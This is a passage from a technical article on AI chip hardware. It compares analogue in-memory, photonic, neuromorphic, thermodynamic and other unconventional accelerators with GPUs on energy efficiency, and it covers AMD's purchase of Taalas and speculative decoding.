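| Stacked flash | In development at memory makers | Extra stacks beside the HBM |
| Arithmetic in HBM's base die | Research proposals | A new type of HBM stack |
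| Optical links | In service between groups of TPUs | Links between racks, then between packages |
| Transformer-only chip (Etched) | First racks shipped, no outside benchmarks | More circuits for softmax and other fixed steps |
| Splittable array (MatX) | Design | Little to add, since tensor cores are already small |
| Wired model (Taalas) | Public demonstration | A separate chip beside the GPU |

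The memory ideas are the easiest for NVIDIA to adopt. Memory makers would sell flash stacks or new HBM to anyone, and NVIDIA, as the largest buyer, could probably get them as early as any start-up.

Designs that can't fit inside a GPU can still work beside one in a rack. NVIDIA does this with Groq's chips and describes the Rubin racks beside them as the "flexible, general-purpose workhorse". AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to build systems that combine Taalas's chips with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026). The purchase closed on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). AMD has also agreed to put Cerebras's chips into its systems this year (권, 2026, *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*).

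AMD hasn't said how the GPU and the wired chip will share the work. They could plausibly use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all in one pass. HC1 could draft eight tokens in half a millisecond. If the large model accepted five of them on average and added one of its own, an H100 running Llama 3 70B would produce six tokens each time it read the weights, and its maximum speed for one user would rise from 47 tokens per second to about 280. A drafting model also doesn't have to be the newest, so the wired chip would stay useful longer.

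Lisa Su, chief executive of AMD, which sells GPUs, said in July that no single chip suits every job, but that GPUs would keep most of the market because they can run new models as they appear. AMD then paid billions for a hardwired chip that can't run new models. The purchase fits her forecast if hardwired chips handle a few stable models and GPUs run everything else.

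## Laboratory prototypes that compute with analogue signals, light, spikes or noise

Taalas's wired chip keeps a model's weights beside the circuits that use them, but those circuits are still digital. Several laboratories want to replace the digital multiplier. A current in a memory cell, light in a filter or a voltage that fluctuates with heat can each perform a calculation through its physical behaviour, using very little energy. Neural networks tolerate rounding, which makes them well suited to such devices. Patel and Singh judge that photonic chips (which compute with light) and neuromorphic ones (which imitate nerve cells) are "not yet production-ready at frontier scale".

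### Currents that add up in a wire

An analogue in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, which is how easily current flows through it. Current equals voltage times conductance, so the cell multiplies an input voltage by its weight. The currents from all the cells in a column add up on a shared wire. Suppose three cells have conductances of 1, 2 and 3 microsiemens and receive 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 volts. Their currents are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 microamps, and the wire carries 1.4 microamps. If 0.1 volts represents an input of 1, this total represents 14, the same result that a column of the TPU's systolic array took three cycles to produce. A conductance can't be negative, so designers use two cells per weight and subtract one current from the other. An N by N array does N² multiply-adds in one step without moving the weights.

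IBM has run the largest well-documented test. In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) describe a 14-nanometre chip with 35 million phase-change memory cells. Each cell holds a small piece of material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when glassy, and electrical pulses set the proportion of each. The chip represents an input by the length of a pulse instead of its voltage, and each column's current charges a capacitor. A tile (one array of cells) can pass its result directly to the next tile as another pulse, without converting it to digital and back.

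The team spread a speech-transcription network of 45 million weights over five chips. The network got 7.45 percent of words wrong in ordinary software and 9.26 percent at best on the chips. In one run on the chips, the error rate rose from 9.48 to 9.89 percent over a week because the cells' conductance slowly drifts. The researchers ran all the recordings through the first chip, saved the results and fed them to the next. A host computer did the steps that the chips had no circuits for, along with one small layer that was too sensitive to noise.

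One of IBM's tiles peaks at 20 trillion operations per joule (equivalent to operations per second per watt), and the best whole chip reached 12.4 trillion. The figure for the complete system is 6.9 trillion, including an estimate for digital circuits that the team has not built. The H100 peaks at 2.8 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic, so the analogue system might be about 2.5 times as efficient, on a network far smaller than a language model. A GPU would fall well short of its peak on such a network, and IBM calculated a factor of 14 in its own comparison with the best MLPerf entry.

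IBM's other chip, Hermes, has 64 cores with 256-by-256 arrays of memory cells. *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing* lists it at 63.1 trillion operations per second and 9.76 trillion operations per joule. In *Automatically Deploying a Sequence-to-Sequence Transformer for Accelerated Discovery*, Büchel demonstrated that Hermes can run a transformer that predicts the products of chemical reactions. Slides by IBM's Le Gallo attribute more than 75 percent of the chip's power to its converters and local digital units, so even memory cells that used no power would cut the total by less than a quarter.

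### What conversion costs

Digital numbers enter an analogue array through digital-to-analogue converters and leave through analogue-to-digital ones. An N by N array needs N of each, so

conversion energy per multiply-add = 2N × (energy per conversion) / N² = 2 × (energy per conversion) / N.

Two figures for the energy per conversion bracket the usual range. Tai and colleagues (2014) measured a converter that drew 84 nanowatts while making 200,000 conversions per second with about nine effective bits, or 0.42 pJ each. That converter is very slow, and faster ones generally use more energy per conversion. *SimSkip* (2026) uses a figure of 1.93 pJ for an 8-bit conversion, taken from a model of converter energy. The table assumes that input conversions use as much energy as output ones, which overstates the total somewhat.

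| Array | Multiply-adds per conversion | pJ per multiply-add, at 1.93 pJ per conversion | pJ per multiply-add, at 0.42 pJ per conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 by 64 | 32 | 0.060 | 0.013 |
| 512 by 512 | 256 | 0.0075 | 0.0016 |

The digital competitor is NVIDIA's low-voltage test chip, made at 5 nanometres. In 4-bit arithmetic it reaches 95.6 trillion operations per joule, or about 0.01 pJ per operation and 0.02 pJ per multiply-add if each multiply-add counts as two operations. With the 1.93 pJ converter, a 64 by 64 array uses about 0.03 pJ per multiply-add on conversion alone, three times the 0.01 pJ figure. At 512 by 512, conversion takes about a third of that figure, so the analogue array could use less energy than the digital chip.

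Real analogue tiles use much more energy than their conversions alone. IBM's 20 trillion operations per joule equals 0.1 pJ per multiply-add, five times the figure for NVIDIA's digital test chip, although IBM used an older manufacturing process and 8-bit inputs. NVIDIA's figure is also flattering because it comes from a tiny chip running slowly without HBM. NVIDIA's products are far less efficient.

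Proponents first reply that the arrays can be made larger, since conversion energy per multiply-add falls as 1/N. The benefit depends on how precise the outputs must be. If the terms of a sum have random signs, a typical total grows with the square root of N. Quadrupling N then doubles the total, and the converter needs one more bit to keep the same smallest step. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) reports that each extra bit takes about four times the power once noise limits the converter, which cancels the whole saving. If the network needs the same number of output bits regardless of the sum's length, the larger array keeps its advantage.

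Better circuits also help. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) cites an analogue design in 28-nanometre silicon that reaches the equivalent of 128 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, compared with 5 trillion for digital arithmetic in a similar process. By the square rule, NVIDIA's 5-nanometre test chip would reach about 24 trillion, so the analogue circuit would be about five times as efficient despite its much older process. This is the best case for analogue arithmetic, and the analogue figure covers only the array and its converters, not the rest of a working accelerator. *IMC-CLINIC* identifies the conversion of partial sums as the main source of lost accuracy.

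Some published efficiency gains over GPUs are too large to reflect the energy of arithmetic alone. *Memristive In‐Memory Object Detection with 128 Mb C‐Doped Ge2Sb2Te5 PCM Chip* reports cutting converter energy by up to 22.3 times and achieving 4,180 times the energy efficiency of GPU implementations. At 4,180 times the H100's peak efficiency, a multiply-add would take 0.00017 pJ, a tenth of the lowest conversion energy in the table, so the GPUs in that comparison were presumably running far below their peak.

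### Analogue chips close to sale

EnCharge, an American start-up, avoids the variation between memory cells by adding up charge on small metal capacitors instead of current through transistors. Its rated efficiency falls as the rating covers more of the machine. Slides by EnCharge's Gopalakrishnan (2025) give about 150 trillion 8-bit operations per joule for the multiply-add circuits in a 16-nanometre process. EnCharge's *EN100* page claims up to 40 trillion for the product's processor cores. According to Peddie's *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (2026), the complete card is meant to reach 200 trillion operations per second at 8.25 watts, or 24 trillion per joule. That would still be more than eight times the H100's peak efficiency, but the EN100 uses the slower, cheaper memory found in laptops.

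TetraMem stores its weights in resistive memory, whose cells change conductance when a voltage moves atoms inside them. It has sent the design for a 12-nanometre chip to the factory. The chip holds 64 million 4-bit weights, and TetraMem is aiming for 50 to 80 trillion operations per joule (Peddie (2026), *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*). Shilov (2026) considers an earlier chip, which TetraMem built with SK Hynix and the University of Southern California, efficient but says it did not demonstrate the approach's full potential (*SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency*).

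Both companies aim at laptops, cameras and small language models because analogue chips have limited capacity. Llama 3 70B would need about 1,100 of TetraMem's new chips, or 3,900 of IBM's, compared with 305 of Groq's. Phase-change cells also wear out and take a lot of energy to rewrite, so Ambrogio and colleagues say that every weight has to be in place before the network runs. Attention multiplies queries by keys that change with each token, so that work has to stay digital.

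### Multiplying with light

A modulator controls how much light passes through it. One common type, the interferometer, splits a beam into two paths, delays one slightly and joins them again. The two waves reinforce or cancel each other, and the fraction of light that gets through is cos²(φ/2), where φ is the delay expressed as an angle. A delay of a quarter of a wavelength (90 degrees) lets half through. If one modulator passes 0.8 of the light to represent an input and the next passes 0.5 to represent a weight, the detector receives 0.4, their product. Detectors turn light into current, so the chip can add many products at once. Light also travels without charging a wire's capacitance, which uses much of a digital chip's energy.

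Two companies described photonic processors in *Nature* in April 2025. Lightmatter, in California, built a package of six chips that ran ordinary neural networks, including the image classifier ResNet and the language model BERT. Lightelligence's PACE solves optimisation problems instead. In September, *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) described a machine from a team based mostly at Microsoft. The best-documented result from 2026 comes from a group at Heidelberg, in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026).

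| Machine | Optical matrix | Precision | Task | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | Four of 128 by 128 | 16-bit numbers with shared scales | ResNet, BERT, Atari games | 0.8 or 1.6 |
| Lightelligence PACE | 64 by 64 | One-bit inputs, 8-bit thresholds | Optimisation puzzle in 5 nanoseconds | – |
| Microsoft | 16 by 16 | 9-bit weights | Handwritten digits | 500 (projected for a far larger machine) |
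| Heidelberg | 9 by 3 | 11 percent error per product | Digits (98.1%), small photographs (72.0%) | 0.022 (projected power) |

Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports 65.5 trillion operations per second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. The processor has 65,536 multipliers, so each performs one operation per nanosecond. In NVIDIA's units, the efficiency is 1.6 trillion operations per joule if Lightmatter counted each multiply-add as one operation, and 0.8 trillion if it counted two. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from 2022, peaks at 1.4 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic, so the photonic processor roughly matches it on this measure. The 78 watts exclude the server, which has two Intel processors for up to eight photonic ones.

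Lightmatter's photonic processor runs models without retraining at close to the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic. Each block of numbers shares a scale, much as in NVFP4. The processor also amplifies its analogue signals before converting them to digital form. Amplifying them eightfold recovers about three bits for sums too small for the converter to register properly, but risks clipping the largest sums. Dedicated circuits have to control each of about a million photonic components to keep the light stable.

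PACE solves Ising problems, a narrower task in which each of many linked items must take one of two values so that the total conflict between them is as small as possible. The chip multiplies a list of zeros and ones by a matrix, compares each result with a threshold to produce a new list, and repeats the process until the list stops changing. Dumé (2025) reports in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* that PACE does this 500 times faster than the best GPU-based systems. One-bit inputs make conversion simple, but few neural networks would work with them. PACE's successor, Lightelligence's *PACE 2*, has a 128 by 128 matrix and 8-bit outputs.

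Microsoft's machine avoids more of the conversions between analogue and digital signals. Sixteen tiny lamps shine onto a reflective panel of pixels that holds the weights, and detectors add up the reflected light. Analogue electronics then apply the nonlinear function and drive the lamps again. Each loop takes about 20 nanoseconds, and the signal stays analogue until it settles. The digit classifier settled in about nine loops, or 180 nanoseconds, but the team recorded it for 6.4 microseconds to average out noise. The machine holds 256 weights at a time and can handle 4,096 by running 16 blocks in turn. The digital layer that prepares each image has 12,544 weights, so most of the classifier's weights are applied outside the optics.

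The figure of 500 trillion operations per joule is calculated for an unbuilt system with 100 million weights in 25 modules drawing 800 watts. That is about 390,000 times as many weights as the present hardware holds.

The efficiency Meyer and colleagues published for a system close to the one they built is about 130 times lower than the H100's. They attribute most of the energy use to converters and amplifiers. Their projected 2.5 watts, shared among nine inputs and three outputs, comes to about 0.2 watts per channel. If power grows with the number of channels and the chip runs at the same speed, a square array would have to be about 590 by 590 to match the H100's peak efficiency. Optical losses make that difficult. *HEANA* (Vatsavai, Karempudi and Thakkar, 2024) cites a limit of 44 by 44 for one common layout that uses tiny rings as modulators, if it is to keep more than four bits of precision.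 Many small arrays could be joined instead, but when Jahannia, Amirany and Dalir (2026) modelled this in *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators*, optical loss and communication limited the speed more than the number of units did.

### Amdahl's law for energy

If arithmetic takes a fraction a of a machine's energy, a device that does it with k times less energy saves a × (1 − 1/k) of the total, with the rest of the machine's energy use unchanged. When arithmetic takes a fifth of the energy, a device that uses ten times less saves 18 percent, and one that used none would save 20 percent.

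The table estimates where the energy goes in the earlier decode example, for one token of Llama 3 70B at one byte per number and 4,096 tokens of context. It uses 0.35 pJ per operation for the H100's on-chip work, including control and caches. For memory, it uses 3.97 pJ per bit, the figure in *SMART-AIMC* (2026) for HBM2, an older generation of HBM. It leaves out idle power.

| | One user | 64 users together |
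|---|---|---|
| Reading weights (millijoules per token) | 2,220 | 35 |
| Reading the key-value cache | 21 | 21 |
| On-chip work | 53 | 53 |
| Saving if the on-chip work were free | 2% | 49% |
| Saving if the weights never moved | 97% | 32% |

Based on the earlier energy comparison, the saving for a single user is negligible. With 64 users, a perfect photonic multiplier that still read its weights from HBM could at most halve the energy. The real saving would be smaller because the 0.35 pJ covers much more than multiplication. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, a 2026 modelling study, also finds that moving data can use more energy than the optical computation.

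Analogue memory arrays do better on this test than photonic processors because they avoid weight reads as well as digital multiplications. But digital chips can also keep weights in place, as Groq does in SRAM and Taalas does in wiring, without converters or drift. Analogue chips therefore have to be denser or reduce the remaining energy use.

Lightmatter acknowledges in its own article that even if computing units used almost no energy, the energy needed to move data would still limit efficiency. The company now works mainly on optical links between chips.

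### Chips that send spikes

Neuromorphic chips save energy because their artificial neurons do work only when a signal, called a spike, reaches them. Each neuron adds up its inputs and sends a spike only when the total crosses a threshold. If the threshold is 10 and inputs of 4, 3 and 5 arrive in turn, the neuron fires when the total reaches 12, then resets. If a tenth of the neurons fire at each step, the chip does about a tenth of the additions it would do if all of them fired. A GPU would usually multiply by the zeros from the inactive neurons too, because picking out the scattered nonzero numbers takes more work than it saves.

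Intel's Loihi 2, a research chip from 2021, has 128 such cores and supports up to a million neurons. Its memory sits beside the neurons, as in Groq's and Cerebras's chips, and its circuits are digital, so it needs no converters. Its spikes can also carry whole numbers.

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that runs on Intel's Loihi 2 chip. The model has 370 million weights, each −1, 0 or 1, and avoids large matrix multiplications. Instead of attention, it uses a running state that it updates for each token. In tests on a GPU, the low-precision number formats that Loihi 2 needs did not reduce the model's accuracy. In preliminary results, the model on Loihi 2 had up to three times the throughput of a transformer on a small GPU for portable devices and used half the energy per token.

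That comparison changes both the model and the chip, so some of the gain may come from the model, which would also use less energy than a transformer if both ran on a GPU. A twofold energy saving is also small compared with the differences between GPU generations, and Llama 3 70B is about 190 times as large as this model.

Hala Point, a larger neuromorphic system that Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Intel says it can exceed 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. It tested this on an artificial network in which 90% of the connections were missing and only 10% of the neurons were active. The chips probably skipped most of the operations counted in that figure, so a network that needs all of its weights would run much less efficiently.

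### Circuits that sample from noise

Some programs need randomness more than exact arithmetic. A generative model, for example, produces one of the many pictures that would fit a description. A digital chip has to do extra arithmetic to generate that randomness, whereas a thermodynamic computer gets it from heat, which makes the voltage in any circuit fluctuate.

Extropic, an American start-up, builds circuits whose output flips at random between 0 and 1. A control signal x sets the fraction of time the output is 1 to 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is about 88 percent when x is 2. The model's weights set how strongly each circuit's control signal depends on its neighbours' outputs. The company's model makes a picture by starting from random pixels and letting the circuits settle several times, each time with weights trained to remove some of the noise.

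Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), of Extropic, estimate in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* that their proposed hardware could match GPUs on a simple benchmark of tiny black-and-white clothing images while using about 10,000 times less energy. They calculated the system's energy use from models of its circuits because no full-size chip existed. A GPU is also a poor baseline for such a small model, because it spends most of its energy on things other than the model's arithmetic. It is unknown whether the approach extends to large colour images, let alone text.

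Normal Computing, another start-up, uses continuous voltages. *Thermodynamic computing system for AI applications* (Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's prototype, a circuit board with eight oscillating cells, all coupled to one another. The coupling strengths represent a matrix A. At a steady temperature, the covariances of the voltages are proportional to the entries of A's inverse, so the inverse can be estimated from measurements of the voltages. For example, if A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), its inverse has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). The two voltages then each have a variance proportional to 2/3, and their covariance is negative, so when one is high the other tends to be low.

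The board inverted eight-by-eight matrices, which any processor can do almost instantly. Precision is a bigger problem than size, because the relative error in an estimated variance is about √(2/n) after n independent readings. An answer good to 1 percent therefore takes 20,000 readings, and one good to 0.1 percent takes two million. Low precision may be acceptable for estimating how uncertain a neural network's predictions are, which the team also tried. In August 2025 the company announced that it had finished designing its first chip.

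The AX100, a chip from the Chinese company Anatrix, solves matrix equations without relying on noise. It represents an equation as a circuit and reads the answer when the voltages stop changing, which takes under 100 nanoseconds, according to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip* (2026). The company says the method reduced the computation needed to update a model's weights by 92 percent in one experiment and 56 percent in another. The chip would be useful mainly with optimisers that solve such equations, which ordinary training doesn't do.

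### Superconducting, reversible and quantum machines

Superconducting logic switches currents that flow without resistance, and each switching operation can use 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules or less. The circuits work only near 4 degrees above absolute zero, and removing one watt of heat there takes several hundred watts of refrigeration. In 2020 a team at Yokohama National University built a 4-bit processor from more than 20,000 superconducting junctions, and estimated that its type of logic would be about 80 times as efficient as 7-nanometre silicon with cooling included. However, superconducting memory holds far less per chip than SRAM, so a language model's weights would have to come from warmer memory. By Amdahl's law, the energy used to move them would cancel most of the gain.

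Reversible logic circuits can run backwards, so they never have to erase a bit and aren't subject to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one. Long before circuits approach that limit, reversible logic would save energy by recycling the charge that ordinary circuits waste. Charging a wire of capacitance C abruptly to voltage V wastes ½CV². Raising the voltage slowly over a time T wastes about CV² × RC/T, where R is the circuit's resistance. If T is 100 times RC, the waste is 50 times smaller, but the circuit is far slower and needs a power supply that can take the charge back. Vaire Computing, a London start-up, made a silicon test chip in 2025 that recovered part of its energy. Matrix multiplication could tolerate slow circuits, as it does on a GPU, but it would need many more of them, which is a drawback because chips cost more than electricity.

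Quantum computers are suited to problems with a small input, a short answer and a huge number of possibilities in between, such as factoring a number or finding the energy of a molecule. They are a poor fit for the matrix products used in machine learning, which have large inputs and outputs. Loading 70 billion weights into a quantum computer takes time proportional to their number, which alone removes any advantage in decode. Each run returns only a sample of the result, so recovering all 8,192 numbers in one output list would require many runs. Quantum computers are also slow. An error-corrected operation takes around a microsecond or longer, and an H100 can do about 500 million 16-bit multiply-adds in a microsecond.

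### Models made for the device

Proponents address the precision problem by training networks to tolerate errors. IBM retrained a small network that recognises spoken keywords while adding noise to its weights and activations. The network then scored 86.1 percent on the chip and 86.75 percent in software. Meyer and colleagues also trained with noise for their photonic chip, whose products were off by 19 percent in a single pass and by 11 percent when it averaged four passes, at a quarter of the speed. The digit classifier stayed near its digital accuracy, but accuracy fell on the harder photograph task. Moving only the last layer to a digital chip improved the photograph score by 6 percent.

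Retraining a large language model for each type of device would be expensive. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) avoids this retraining by mixing the numbers with Hadamard transforms, as NVIDIA does for NVFP4, so that no single large value uses up a converter's range. On simpler arrays, the transformed model matched or beat the unmodified model on more expensive arrays. But the transforms run digitally, and the paper notes that digital operations can become the bottleneck in energy and area.

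Designers can also remove converters. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) calls their overhead the "ADC wall" and says that an ideal accelerator would stay analogue throughout. Errors then pass from layer to layer, and in IBM's speech network they grew faster than the errors of the separate layers would suggest. *Neuromorphic photonic computing with an electro-optic analog memory* proposes storing weights as charge beside the photonic units, and estimates a 26-fold power saving over SRAM with converters. The charge leaks, but the network stayed above 90 percent accuracy on handwritten digits as long as the memory held its value for at least 100 times the duration of one pass through the network.

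The most ambitious approach is to choose algorithms that suit the device. Microsoft's machine runs equilibrium models, which apply the same layer until the answer stops changing. Each pass pulls the signal back towards the answer, which corrects some of the noise. On a digital chip, these models take about nine times as long as an ordinary network of the same size. A machine 100 times as efficient per operation would therefore be only about 11 times as efficient per answer if a GPU could get equally good results from a single pass. On handwritten digits, the equilibrium model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one.

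Supporters can point to the hardware lottery, since researchers have spent more than a decade finding networks that run well on GPUs and very little time on networks for chips that compute with light or noise. Equilibrium models might turn out to be better at reasoning, as Kalinin and colleagues suggest, but the extra passes would then be worthwhile on any hardware, including GPUs. Until one of these algorithms matches transformers on work that customers pay for, the maker of a chip that depends on it has to persuade them to change their model as well as their hardware.
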